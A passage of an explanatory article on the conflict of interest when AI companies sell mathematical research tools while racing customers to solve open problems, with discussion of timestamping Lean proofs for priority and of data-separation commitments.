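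A hash of a complete Lean proof is much stronger evidence than a hash of a prose draft, which shows only that certain text existed. Readers can later run the Lean file and confirm that the theorem was already proved on that date. Buckmaster says the pair had verified their proof by 22 August. Timestamping the Lean files that evening would have taken a few minutes and allowed others to check his claim.

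None of this would have made them first, because priority usually goes to whoever publishes first. For example, Wolfgang Doeblin, a young French soldier, sent a sealed envelope to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in February 1940 and died that June. The Academy opened it in 2000 and found that he had anticipated part of the calculus of random processes that Kiyosi Itô developed a few years later. Mathematicians now honour Doeblin for it, but the subject is still called Itô calculus. A timestamp can't stop anyone else from publishing first, but it can show that someone reached a result independently and, in a dispute over training, which ideas existed before the model did.

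### A supplier that is also a competitor

When OpenAI launched the free academic accounts in July, it wrote that its strategy was not to choose the important scientific problems or "try to solve them all ourselves". Five weeks later it set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem. A mathematician who had read the July statement could fairly be surprised by this, although it doesn't strictly contradict the statement, since science has plenty of other problems.

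OpenAI has a conflict of interest even if it has never misused a draft. It sells researchers a tool, receives their unfinished work through it, and gains publicity by solving the same problems before they do. Anthropic is in a similar position. It sells Claude to mathematicians, and Smithsonian Magazine notes that Alpöge used one of its models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, another famous problem.

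Some people think all these companies read customers' chats and copy their ideas. Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter, told Axios, "This is what all the labs do every day." He offered no evidence in the remarks quoted.

OpenAI has a good commercial reason not to steal customers' work deliberately. It depends on businesses that put their source code and plans into its products, and many of them would leave if they caught it doing so. Their business is worth more to it than one theorem. This reason applies particularly to work from large companies, which have lawyers and contracts. It is weaker for an individual on a default plan, because fear of losing customers deters a company only from what customers can detect. It also doesn't apply to training that the terms permit, where no employee has to decide to take anything.

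Other industries have dealt with this conflict by separating the two businesses. Amazon runs a marketplace and also sells its own goods there, and in 2022 it settled a European Commission case by promising not to use other sellers' non-public data to compete with them. An AI company could similarly promise to keep customers' research out of any model it uses to work on open problems, and let an outside auditor check. It would lose some useful training data. With such a promise in place, OpenAI could have given Thom and Buckmaster a much better answer than the ones they got.

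OpenAI has since changed how it handles its own discoveries. On 26 October it announced three more results and a plan for publishing them. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that OpenAI had already handed the work to expert "shepherds" to complete. This may lead to better papers and fairer references. But the shepherds start after OpenAI has a result, so the plan doesn't help a mathematician whose own proof is still in Codex.
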